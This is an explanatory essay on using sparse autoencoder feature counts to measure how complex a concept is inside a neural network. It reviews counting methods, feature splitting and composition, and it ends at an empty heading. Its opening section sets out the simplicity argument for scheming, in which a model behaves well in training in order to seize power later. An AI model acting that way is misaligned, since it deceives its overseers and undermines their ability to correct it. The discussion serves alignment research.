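# Sparse autoencoder feature counts as a measure of concept complexity

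## Why count features: simplicity arguments and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each entry stands for something recognizable, such as French text or a mention of a dog. Researchers built these tools to see what language models represent, but the number of dictionary entries a concept takes up, its feature count, also seems to measure how complicated the concept is for the network. Some arguments about the goals of future AI systems depend on this kind of complexity.

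### The simplicity argument for scheming

A model is scheming if it behaves well in training to gain power later. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, compares developers to a child who has inherited a large company and must hire someone to run it. The candidates may all give the same answers at the interview, but some sincerely want to help, others do whatever looks good to the child, and a few play along until they control the company and can use it for their own ends.

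Training has the same difficulty, because a schemer and a model that sincerely pursues the intended goal can earn identical reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a similar point about a wider range of predictions, such as that AIs will pursue reward for its own sake or some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each prediction is supported by the fact that an AI with that motivation would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favors, so something besides behavior has to determine which motivation training produces. Machine learning researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever leads a training process to one solution when several fit the data equally well. One candidate is a preference for simple solutions.

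Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, set out the resulting argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk. He measures a model's simplicity by how much code it would take to write down the algorithm in its weights. He then divides the model into a world model, a procedure for finding ways to reach a goal, and the goal itself. Any model that does well on hard tasks needs a good world model and a good procedure, so Hubinger treats their lengths as equal across candidate models and compares only the length of the goal.

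A model with the intended goal built in must encode that whole goal. A model with a pointer to the intended goal, such as "whatever these people want", must specify the pointer precisely enough that it never picks out the wrong thing. A schemer can have any long-term goal (paperclips, stamps, gold coins), because any of them gives it a reason to do well in training and so survive to pursue the goal later. The length of the schemer's description stays fixed while the other two grow with the complexity of what the developers want, so for a complex enough training goal the schemer has the shortest description. Hubinger grants that schemers are slower, since they must also reason about why good behavior serves their goals. He doubts this will prevent scheming, because he expects the models that generalize best to come from training that favors simplicity over speed.

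Hubinger leaves open how large the advantage is, but he thinks its size matters a great deal. He describes developers as being some number of bits "underwater". If the number is ten, a modest fix such as combining several models might be enough, but if it is ten thousand, developers might have to redesign the training process completely.

### What the argument needs measured

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the size of the advantage in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He calls Hubinger's notion re-writing simplicity, because it measures how long the program would be if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language like Python. The answer depends on the language, as it does for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Carlsmith mostly works with parameter simplicity instead, which is measured by the number of parameters (weights)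 the network uses to encode the algorithm. He thinks training could plausibly favor algorithms that use fewer parameters, because the network can use the spare ones for other tasks that raise reward.

He begins with a rough ceiling on what a simple goal could save. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. That leaves about a million parameters for each, so a schemer whose goal makes no reference to honesty saves around a millionth of the model's capacity. (The million is an average, and a single concept could cost more.)

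Even this overstates how many parameters the schemer saves, because it needs the concept of honesty anyway to understand what its trainers reward and fake it. The comparison should therefore count only the extra parameters needed to make a concept a goal once the network already has that concept. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may well take more parameters to represent, but if a model's goal amounts to "go for that", with "that" pointing at a concept in its world model, it is hard to see why pointing at wabi-sabi should take many more parameters than pointing at pleasure.

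A model might need slightly more parameters to point to a complex concept than to a simple one. If its concepts were stored in a database with the simple ones first, pleasure might be at location 15 and wabi-sabi at location 125,355, which is a longer address. Carlsmith bounds the difference by supposing that the model has 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own address, so at one parameter per bit, pointing to an average concept takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest. That is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small. He also notes that a schemer's additional reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect might itself take parameters, and 50 would be enough to cancel the saving.

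But whether fifty bits is small depends on how strongly training prefers short descriptions. Fifty bits is a negligible share of a model's capacity. Yet if each extra bit halved the chance that training picks a model, as in the simplicity priors of algorithmic information theory, a model that needed fifty more bits would be about a quadrillion times less likely to be picked. Carlsmith declines to assume any such rule, and he is wary of what a very strong preference for simplicity would imply. If "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, the argument would imply that training produces a hydrogen-maximizing schemer even if the training was all about gold coins.

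The argument therefore needs a way to compare the complexity of goals inside a network that already holds many concepts. Robert Kirk's comment on Hubinger's post seems to supply one. He suggested that a model's goal would use the same internal vocabulary as its world model, and would be a concept, or a weighted combination of concepts, from that vocabulary. Kirk inferred that any such goal would be very simple to specify, and that scheming was less likely than Hubinger thought. On his view, one could also measure a goal's complexity by counting the concepts it combines, since a goal that combines k concepts needs k addresses and k weights. With Carlsmith's fifty-bit addresses, the addresses take at most 150 bits for a goal that combines three concepts and at most 2,000 bits for one that combines forty.

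"Honesty" is a single word in English, but a network might represent it with one feature or with forty. If someone could list the network's features and count how many go into honesty, reward or paperclips, the count would closely resemble the measurement that the simplicity argument lacks.

### Features as directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes an activation vector, x, for every token. This vector is a list of n numbers, or equivalently a point in n-dimensional space, where n is often several thousand.

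Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, work from the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions in this space. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, and when the feature is present with strength fᵢ, it adds fᵢdᵢ to the activation vector. The whole vector is then roughly a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The usual example comes from word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

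The definition of a feature is less settled, and any count depends on it. If any function of the input qualified, "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat", and one could get any count one liked. Restricting the term to properties that people understand would exclude those that a network has discovered and people have not, such as a chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold. Elhage and colleagues lean toward defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, an individual unit of a layer. They concede that this definition is slightly circular, and they are not firmly committed to it.

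We cannot simply count the neurons in an actual network, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Using these directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others that overlap with it appear slightly active too.

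The trade is worthwhile when features are rare. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A simple nonlinear decoder interprets a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It fails only when both are present, because they cancel and it outputs 0 for each. This happens with probability p², so the total expected squared error is 2p². Storing the first feature perfectly and always outputting 0 for the second gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half. With p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it.

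### The sparse autoencoder

In that example the directions were known in advance, but researchers studying a trained network have only the activation vectors and must infer both the directions and the strengths. Standard methods such as principal component analysis return at most n directions, which is too few if the network uses superposition. Researchers can get a usable answer only because, under the hypothesis, few features are active at once.

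A sparse autoencoder attacks the problem in two steps. Its encoder turns the activation vector into a list of M strengths, where M is usually much larger than n, and its decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of the original vector:

f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here W and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and σ is a function that sets many entries to exactly zero. Each of the M positions is a latent. A latent's row of W, its entry in b and the function σ determine when it is active, and its column of D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The M latents make up the dictionary, and M is the dictionary size.

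Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activation vectors:

||x − x̂||² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. In the second, S is a penalty that grows as f becomes less sparse, and the coefficient λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to reconstruction error. Training uses no labels, so the autoencoder gets no information about which concepts people care about.

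Versions of the sparse autoencoder differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied the L1 version to a small language model. This version sets S to the sum of the latents' strengths, so it penalizes strong activity as well as frequent activity. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) adapted the TopK version to language models. This version drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active latents on each input. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) uses the JumpReLU version, which gives each latent a threshold below which its strength becomes zero, and sets S to the number of latents that remain active. That number is called L0, and researchers usually report its average over many inputs.

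Bricken and colleagues chose a relatively weak method of searching for sparse sums, partly because a more powerful one might recover features from the activations that the network itself could never extract. An encoder with one matrix and a simple nonlinearity is about as powerful as a layer of the network. Limiting the encoder this way makes sense for a count that is supposed to reflect the network's own use of resources, although a similar architecture does not prove that the encoder and the network pick out the same features.

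### Concept, feature and latent

This section distinguishes between concepts, features and latents. A concept is a property of inputs that people can name. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines it as a qualitative characteristic that a given input may or may not have. "Starts with S" is a concept, and would be one even if no neural network existed. A feature is a property that the network represents in its activations, whether or not anyone has found it. A latent is an entry in a particular autoencoder's dictionary. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) distinguishes features from latents in much the same way, describing features as what the model operates on and a latent as a learned direction that may encode a feature.

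The literature uses the word "feature" loosely. Bricken and colleagues and Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the entries of their dictionaries features. "Feature count" follows that usage and means the number of latents that a stated procedure attributes to a concept. Shi and colleagues prefer "latents" because a researcher still has to establish that the entries match the network's features. They stress that researchers choose the dictionary size before training, while the number of features in the network is unknown. A dictionary with 30 million latents is therefore not evidence that the network has 30 million features.

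It is also unclear whether the network has a definite set of features to match. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They take no position, though they lean toward thinking that features exist beyond any individual model. If features are just a convenient description, a count could still be useful, but it would tell us about that description rather than the network.

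A low loss also doesn't guarantee that a dictionary reveals the network's structure. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly with a single active latent, by having a latent for every possible vector. It would have the best possible accuracy and sparsity but reveal no structure at all. In this dictionary, the number of latents for "starts with S" would be the number of different activation vectors that S-words can produce, and only one would be active on any one S-word. Neither count measures how the network represents the first letter of a word.

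A count of latents measures complexity only if latents correspond to features in a stable way. The correspondence need not be one to one. If every feature reliably produced three latents, all counts would be three times too high, but comparisons between concepts would still be correct. Comparisons become unreliable if the number of latents per feature depends on training choices and differs from concept to concept. Suppose that doubling the autoencoder's dictionary size doubled the number of latents for "starts with S" but left the number for "blue" unchanged. This could reverse which concept has more latents, even though the network, and therefore the complexity of each concept within it, had not changed.

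## How the features in a concept are counted

Researchers have four main ways to attribute latents to a concept. They can count the latents that are active on an example of it, find the fewest latents from which a classifier can recognize it, look for latents whose label or direction matches it, or change latents and see whether the network behaves differently. Most studies that use these methods have another purpose, such as comparing autoencoders or editing images, and they do not always report the counts.

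### Counting active latents

The simplest procedure counts the latents that are active on a single input, a number called L0. For a word that spans several tokens, *Beyond a Bag of Features* counts each latent once if it is active on any of those tokens.

This count reflects everything in the input. The word "shovel" might activate latents for tools, nouns and English text, and the count would include them all. One could try to isolate a concept by adding it to the input and counting again. If "shovel" activates 40 latents and "yellow shovel" activates 46, "yellow" would seem to account for six.

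The subtraction works only if the new property adds latents and leaves the old ones active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tested this with 200 sequences of phrases, each placing up to five adjectives before a noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on the bare noun should have stayed active, but some became inactive as the description became more specific. The difference of six could therefore be ten latents gained and four lost. In artificial data built from known directions, however, sufficiently wide autoencoders came close to adding latents without removing any.

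The procedure fails completely with a TopK autoencoder, because L0 has a fixed limit and "yellow shovel" cannot have a higher count than "shovel". *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) describes an autoencoder that has no sparsity penalty and lets the number of active latents vary with the input. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it averaged 24 active latents per image. This number could vary with complexity, but the count would still include everything in the photograph.

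### The smallest sufficient probe

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses only k latents. To count the features in a concept, a researcher needs labeled examples, such as tokens that start with L and tokens that don't. The researcher ranks the latents by how useful they look, then trains probes on the top one, the top two and so on until one performs well enough. The count is the value of k for that probe, so it depends heavily on the performance threshold the researcher chooses.

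In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, represents the first letter of a word. They ranked the latents by training a classifier on all of them with a penalty that favors small weights. For each k from 1 to 15, they then built a probe from the k latents with the largest weights. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of the tokens it flags that start with the letter) and recall (the share of the tokens starting with the letter that it flags). If adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of the concept.

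In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, this rule assigns two latents to "starts with L" and one to "starts with N". Adding a second latent sharply raised the L probe's F1 but barely improved the N probe's. One of the L latents is active on tokens that start with a lowercase l and the other on tokens that start with a capital L. The network may have a separate feature for each, or the autoencoder may have split a single feature in two, but the count is the same either way. N also has a capital and a lowercase form, so it is hard to see why L should be more complex.

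Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, used a rule based on a target instead. Baker looked for latents that represent 20 kinds of object, such as birds and sandwiches, in the image generator SDXL-Turbo. The method first marks which patches of each generated image contain the object. It then ranks latents by how much more of the total activity they account for on that object than on the others. The count is the smallest k whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe that reads all 5,120 latents:

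k = min{k ≤ 64 : accuracy(top k) ≥ 0.95 × accuracy(all latents)}

If no probe with up to 64 latents reaches the target, the method returns 64, the largest k it allows. A result of 64 can therefore mean that the concept needs exactly 64 latents, that it needs more, or that the top-ranked latents don't represent it well. To save time, Baker uses a binary search, which assumes that accuracy never falls as k grows. Baker publishes editing scores for each object but not the values of k, so we can't tell whether birds took fewer latents than sandwiches.

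A concept spread thinly over many latents can look very simple under the improvement rule and complex under the target rule. Suppose a probe scores 0.60 with one latent and gains 0.02 with each further latent, reaching 0.90 with all 16 in the dictionary. No single step exceeds 0.03, so the improvement rule gives a count of one. The target rule gives a count of 14, because the probe needs that many latents to reach the required score of 0.855.

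Accuracy also causes a problem when a concept is rare. If an object fills a tenth of the image patches, a probe that always predicts "no" is 90% accurate. If the full probe is 94% accurate, the target is 89.3%, so the probe that always predicts "no" passes. Small objects could therefore get low counts just because they are small. F1 avoids this problem because a probe that never predicts "yes" has zero recall.

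Most evaluations fix k in advance and report accuracy, rather than finding the k a concept needs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the one or five most informative latents on 113 classification tasks for its language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six benchmarks and found this 113-task version the most reliable. With five latents, a difference in accuracy of 0.008 between two runs was enough to rule out noise. An older version with five tasks and one latent required a difference of 0.035. That is slightly more than the 0.03 step in the improvement rule, though the comparison is rough because one is an average accuracy and the other an F1 score for a single letter. When Chanin ranked a group of similar autoencoders by the older benchmark, the rankings for one latent and for ten latents were negatively correlated (−0.4). The dictionary that seems to represent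 concepts most compactly can therefore depend on the choice of k.

A low count may also be due to chance, since a few of an autoencoder's tens of thousands of latents will match almost any concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed core parts of some autoencoders at random values. Probes that read only the best latent were about as accurate on these autoencoders as on fully trained ones. A count of one is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned the concept, and even weaker evidence that the concept is simple.

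### Matching labels and directions

Another approach is to count the latents in the dictionary whose labels fit the concept. To label a latent, researchers usually collect texts or images that activate it and ask a language model what they have in common, as *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) explains. The threshold is a judgment about words, such as whether a latent for "navy uniforms" counts toward "blue".

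The procedure assumes that labels are accurate, but an inaccurate label can pass a reasonable test. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. For each autoencoder and letter, they found the most selective latent among those active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. That latent matched the letter well in only 5% of the 936 cases. For instance, the latent for b was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to represent something like "b near the start". A language model wrote a short rule for the b latent that scored an F1 of 0.93 on a sample of new tokens, but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. If we counted latents labeled "starts with b", we would be counting latents for a similar but different concept.

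One can also count latents without words, by comparing directions. The weights of a probe trained on the original activations form a direction, which one can compare with the direction each latent adds or the direction its encoder reads. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Chanin and colleagues found that for each letter, one latent, or at most a couple, was clearly more similar to the probe than the rest.

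A latent that is only weakly aligned with a concept's direction can still contribute much of it. One autoencoder had a main latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. On the word "short", the main latent was inactive, a case of absorption, while the "short" latent was about five times as strong as the main latent usually was. It therefore supplied roughly the usual amount of the "starts with S" direction. A cosine similarity cutoff of 0.3 would leave the "short" latent out of the count, while a cutoff of 0.1 would include it.

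Looking at latents one at a time also misses concepts that several latents represent together. If a concept's direction is an equal mix of two perpendicular latents, it has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each. With a cutoff of 0.8, the count is zero, even though the two latents together reproduce the concept perfectly. *Line of Sight* (2025) avoids this by searching for a weighted sum of a few latent directions that approximates the concept's direction, then counting the latents in the sum. The researcher chooses how to balance closeness of fit against the number of latents, so requiring a closer fit can raise the count.

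### Removing and amplifying latents

A latent can match a concept without affecting what the network does. To test for an effect, researchers choose a behavior, set a latent's strength to zero (an ablation) and run the rest of the network. They count the latents whose ablation changes the behavior by more than some threshold.

Chanin and colleagues measured the model's score for a word's correct first letter minus its average score for the other letters. For the word "short", removing the "short" latent affected this difference much more than removing any other latent. After they took the S direction out of the "short" latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect, which is good evidence that the S component was responsible.

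A latent whose removal has no effect is harder to interpret. If two latents each supply enough information for the network to get the answer right, removing either one alone doesn't change the answer. An experiment that removes latents one at a time would then give the concept a count of zero. Removing them in groups avoids this, but researchers have to choose which groups to try.

Baker tested whether the latents that the probes selected could also remove an object from an image or insert it, with a separate classifier judging the results. The removal score averages two shares: the share of images of the object in which the classifier no longer recognizes it, and the share of images of other objects that the classifier still identifies correctly. Leaving every image unchanged would score about 0.5. With the editing strength chosen by trial, the selected latents scored 1.00 for bears and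 frogs but 0.51 for humans, so they removed almost no humans.

Yet the "human" latents did well on the other causal test, insertion, even though removing them had little effect. Adding them changed the classifier's score for "human" 2.6 times as much as its scores for the other objects, close to the average ratio for all 20 objects. Baker points out that later parts of the network, or the text prompt, can restore an object after an edit. But an earlier method, SAeUron, which tries between 1 and 30 latents and keeps the number that gives the best edits, scored 0.87 on removing humans. Removing a concept may require different latents from the ones that suffice to recognize it.

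The choice of latents seems clear for some objects. Baker compared ESSI with SAeUron and two other ways of selecting latents. When an automatic procedure set the strength, all four had identical insertion scores for frogs, rabbits and waterfalls, as one would expect if they had picked the same latents. For "architectures" the scores ranged from 1.1 to 5.8. The latent count for architectures therefore probably depends on the selection method, while the count for frogs might not.

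Chanin found serious problems in two benchmarks that remove the N latents most relevant to a concept. With N at 500, both scores fell as autoencoders trained for longer, as if training made them worse. In artificial data where the correct features were known, one benchmark's scores were also negatively correlated with the autoencoders' true quality at large N. These benchmarks rate whole dictionaries and don't count the latents for a concept, but causal counts also remove the most relevant latents, so a causal count that involves many latents needs an independent check.

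### Whether counts follow difficulty

If a feature count measures complexity, concepts that are more complex by some other standard should tend to have higher counts. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) report a similar relationship for passages of text in *AdaptiveK*. They asked GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, to score the complexity of passages from 0 to 10, based on factors such as vocabulary, syntax and density of ideas. Passages with higher scores activated more latents in their autoencoder, and the relationship was nearly linear.

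The relationship is there by design. A linear probe predicts the complexity score from the network's activations, and a formula converts the prediction into the number of latents that the autoencoder may keep:

k = 20 + 300 / (1 + e^(−s(u − 0.5)))

Here u is the predicted score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s sets how steeply k rises. A passage halfway up the scale gets 170 latents whatever it is about. Plotting k against complexity therefore mostly shows that the probe predicts the scores fairly well.

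The reconstruction results are more informative. Yao and colleagues found that their autoencoder reproduced activations more accurately than autoencoders with a fixed number of latents at the same average L0. This would be expected if complex passages need more latents, but the training procedure also differed in other ways. In any case, the scores are for passages, and a complex passage may simply mention many simple concepts.

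Zhang and colleagues come closer to the right comparison by asking how many latents it takes to pick out a single concept. They start with the geometry of an autoencoder that uses the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero. Each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so a single latent can pick out a concept exactly only if one boundary separates all the concept's examples from everything else. A concept surrounded by others needs several boundaries. On a flat sheet, for example, three lines can form a triangle around a cluster of points, and the three corresponding latents can be set up so that they are all active together only inside the triangle.

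To compute their count, N\*, they rank latents by how well each one picks out the concept alone, then require the top N to be active together. N\* is the smallest N that gives the highest F1, up to a limit of 20 on real data. A k-sparse probe combines latents differently. The two latents for lowercase and capital L help a probe because either one is evidence for the letter. Requiring both to be active would pick out almost nothing, so that pair could not give L an N\* of two.

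The geometry also implies that some concepts have no exact count, because flat boundaries can only approximate a smoothly curved region. Zhang and colleagues show that with m well-chosen latents, the approximation error can shrink at least as fast as m^(−2/(r−1)), where r is the number of dimensions the region occupies. Halving this bound takes twice as many latents in three dimensions and four times as many in five. The count for such a concept depends on how much error one accepts.

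Results on artificial two-dimensional data partly follow the theory. For a concept surrounded by others, F1 rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven. For an easy concept at the edge, one latent was enough for a perfect score in some autoencoders. In another, one latent scored 0.475, and it took three to reach 0.996. That autoencoder needed more latents because its dictionary had none with a boundary in the right place, not because the concept was harder.

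For real data, Zhang and colleagues used photographs from ten classes and sentences from Yelp reviews rated one to five stars. They measured a concept's difficulty by how often a linear classifier confused it with the others. The easiest concepts were tench (a kind of fish) and one-star reviews, and the hardest were chain saws and four-star reviews. This measure is not fully independent of the feature count, because a single ReLU latent could pick out any concept that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. However, a trained dictionary may not contain that latent.

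The linear classifier for tench made about one error in 100,000. In one ReLU autoencoder, however, the best single latent scored only 0.446 and five together scored 0.768, while in a TopK autoencoder a single latent scored 0.98. Tench, the easiest class in the collection, can therefore look like a one-latent or a five-latent concept, depending on the autoencoder. For chain saws and four-star reviews, Zhang and colleagues plot F1 against the number of latents but state no value of N\*, so their figures don't establish that hard concepts have higher counts than easy ones.

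Among autoencoders with the same dictionary size, the count (N\*) tended to rise with L0. The average rank correlation was between 0.76 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. When L0 is high, latents tend to be active on many kinds of input, so it takes several to isolate one concept. Each latent may cover only part of the concept when L0 is low, so requiring a second one loses too many examples. Larger ReLU dictionaries tended to need fewer latents (a correlation of −0.68 for the photographs and −0.40 for the reviews), though this varied widely between concepts.

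The count also depended on the type of autoencoder. With ReLU autoencoders, 13 of the 15 concepts scored best with several latents. But when Zhang and colleagues considered ReLU and TopK autoencoders together, 12 scored best with a single TopK latent. A TopK latent is active only when it ranks above most of the others, so a count of one leaves out the other latents that help determine when it is active.

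### One concept, three counts

In this invented example, a dictionary has five latents related to the color blue. A researcher adds them to a probe in the order shown, and separately sets each one to zero while the model completes the sentence "On a clear day the sky is".

| Label of the latent | Probe's F1 after adding it | Drop in the probability of "blue" when it is zero |
|---|---:|---:|
| The English word "blue" | 0.78 | 2 points |
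| Words for blue in other languages | 0.88 | 0 points |
| Navy and other dark blues | 0.90 | 1 point |
| Blue as a political color | 0.91 | 0 points |
| Clear skies and open sea | 0.91 | 35 points |

"Blue" has a count of two under the probe rule, which requires each new latent to raise F1 by more than 0.03. Matching by label gives four, because four labels refer to blue. The causal test gives one if it requires a drop of at least 10 points, and neither of the other procedures includes that latent. If "square" had counts of three, two and one by the same procedures, it would be more complex than "blue" according to the probe, less complex according to the labels and equally complex according to the causal test.

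## How dictionary size changes the count

Researchers who use the same counting procedure can still get different counts for "blue" if their dictionaries differ in size. A larger dictionary may replace one broad latent with several narrower ones, called feature splitting. It may also merge separate features, such as "blue" and "square", into one latent for the combination, called composition. Splitting raises the count of a broad concept. Composition can raise the count of a simple concept and lower the count of a complicated one.

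### One latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, when they compared dictionaries of several sizes for the same one-layer language model. One of their examples was base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had a single base64 latent, which seemed to be active on every token of base64 strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

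Three latents in the larger dictionary together covered roughly the same tokens as a single latent in the smaller one. One was active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third followed no obvious rule until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that activated it and found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

The network's predictions suggest that it may represent letters and digits in base64 differently. Its tokenizer joins neighboring digits into one token, so the token after a group of digits is never another digit. The digit latent therefore supports digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does. If the network does represent letters and digits separately, the 512-latent dictionary undercounts the features in base64.

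Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features". These would often lie in tight clusters of similar directions, and a small dictionary would return one latent that blends the features in each cluster. Counts would then settle at a correct value as dictionaries grew. But Gao and colleagues pointed out that an unlimited dictionary could also have one latent per activation vector, so this can't be true of every autoencoder. Tracing each narrow latent back to a single broad one can't correct for splitting either, because latents also merge. Bricken and colleagues found both splitting and merging when they followed three latents for technical writing into larger dictionaries.

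Splitting can also happen when a feature has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a case that Makelov and colleagues constructed with artificial data in 100 dimensions. Each data point comes from one of two equally common round clouds with no internal structure, so the data contain only two features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents still had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two, for every penalty weight they tried up to about 7. The additional latents presumably fit some of the random scatter within each cloud. Counting the latents for one cloud might therefore give a number in the hundreds, although the cloud is a single feature.

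Makelov and colleagues also found heavy splitting in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the network should complete with "Mary". Whether Mary's name came first or second is useful for this task and has only two possible values, but the autoencoder spread it over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of sentences with no apparent theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents play different roles in the network. The count also rises in the base64 case, but there the network's predictions differ between letters and digits.

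### How composition reverses a ranking

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates composition with a network that represents three colors (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). Each input is one colored shape. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each color and one for each shape, while a dictionary with nine can have one for each combination.

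| Dictionary | Latents needed for "blue" | Latents needed for "blue square" | Latents active on a blue square |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six latents: three colors, three shapes | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Nine latents: one per combination | 3 | 1 | 1 |

With the nine-latent dictionary, a probe needs three latents to recognize "blue", one each for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles. If all nine combinations are equally common, the probe's F1 is 0.5 with one of these latents, 0.8 with two and 1 with all three. It needs only one latent to recognize "blue square". With the six-latent dictionary, it needs one latent for "blue" and two for "blue square". The network is the same in both cases, but the larger dictionary makes "blue" look more complex than "blue square".

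The sparsity penalty favors the dictionary with nine latents. Both dictionaries can reconstruct every input perfectly, but a blue square activates two of the six latents and only one of the nine, so an L0 penalty is half as large with nine. An L1 penalty is also lower. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular, every direction has length 1 and each feature has strength 1. Two separate latents then have a total strength of 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between them has a strength of √2, about 1.41.

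A dictionary with room for all fifteen latents wouldn't solve the problem, because the nine combinations already give the lowest penalty and the six general latents would stay unused. The count for "blue" would also depend on the number of shapes. If the network represented ten shapes, a dictionary of combinations would need ten latents for "blue", even though the color hadn't changed.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

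Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the size each time from 768 latents to 98,304. They compared the dictionaries by "stitching", which means adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. They call the latent novel if the error falls, because it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and now includes it twice, so they call the added latent a reconstruction latent.

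There are too many possible groups of latents to test them all, so latents were compared by direction as a shortcut. A latent in the larger dictionary counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. Of the larger dictionary's 1,536 latents, 657 were novel relative to the smaller dictionary's 768. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's squared error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 on other inputs, a gap twice as large as the larger dictionary's. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

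When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the latents had a close counterpart, so chance variation in training probably accounts for few of the 657. A small dictionary can therefore give a concept a count of zero, or represent it only through latents for other things, even when the network's activations carry information about it.

Reconstruction latents have to replace old latents instead of joining them. Leask and colleagues linked latents across the two dictionaries when their similarity exceeded 0.7, then swapped each linked group as a whole. In some groups, one old latent had simply split into two new ones. In others, a new latent resembled several old ones, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". Swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, as one would expect if new latents combine old ones. Their effect on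 accuracy is unclear, because the main text reports that swaps improved it on average, but an appendix reports that they generally increased the error.

With a cutoff of 0.7, a combination of existing features can also be counted as new. An equal mix of two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 with each, just above the cutoff. An equal mix of three has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as new even if the smaller dictionary already had all three. For two dictionaries trained on Gemma-2-2B, Leask and colleagues lowered the cutoff to 0.4. Whether a feature counts as new information or old information in a new form therefore depends partly on the researcher's judgment.

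The average number of latents active on an input (L0) was 35.2 in the smallest GPT-2 dictionary and only 43.9 in the largest, which had 128 times as many latents. Counting the latents active on an input may therefore be less sensitive to dictionary size than counting every latent whose label fits a concept. But the active latents may represent different things in dictionaries of different sizes, even when their average number is similar.

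The effect of dictionary size varies between concepts. Leask and colleagues trained single-latent probes on eight classification datasets. Accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with dictionary size, and the pattern differed between datasets. A formula that corrects the count for dictionary size on one concept might therefore fail on another.

### Taking latents apart

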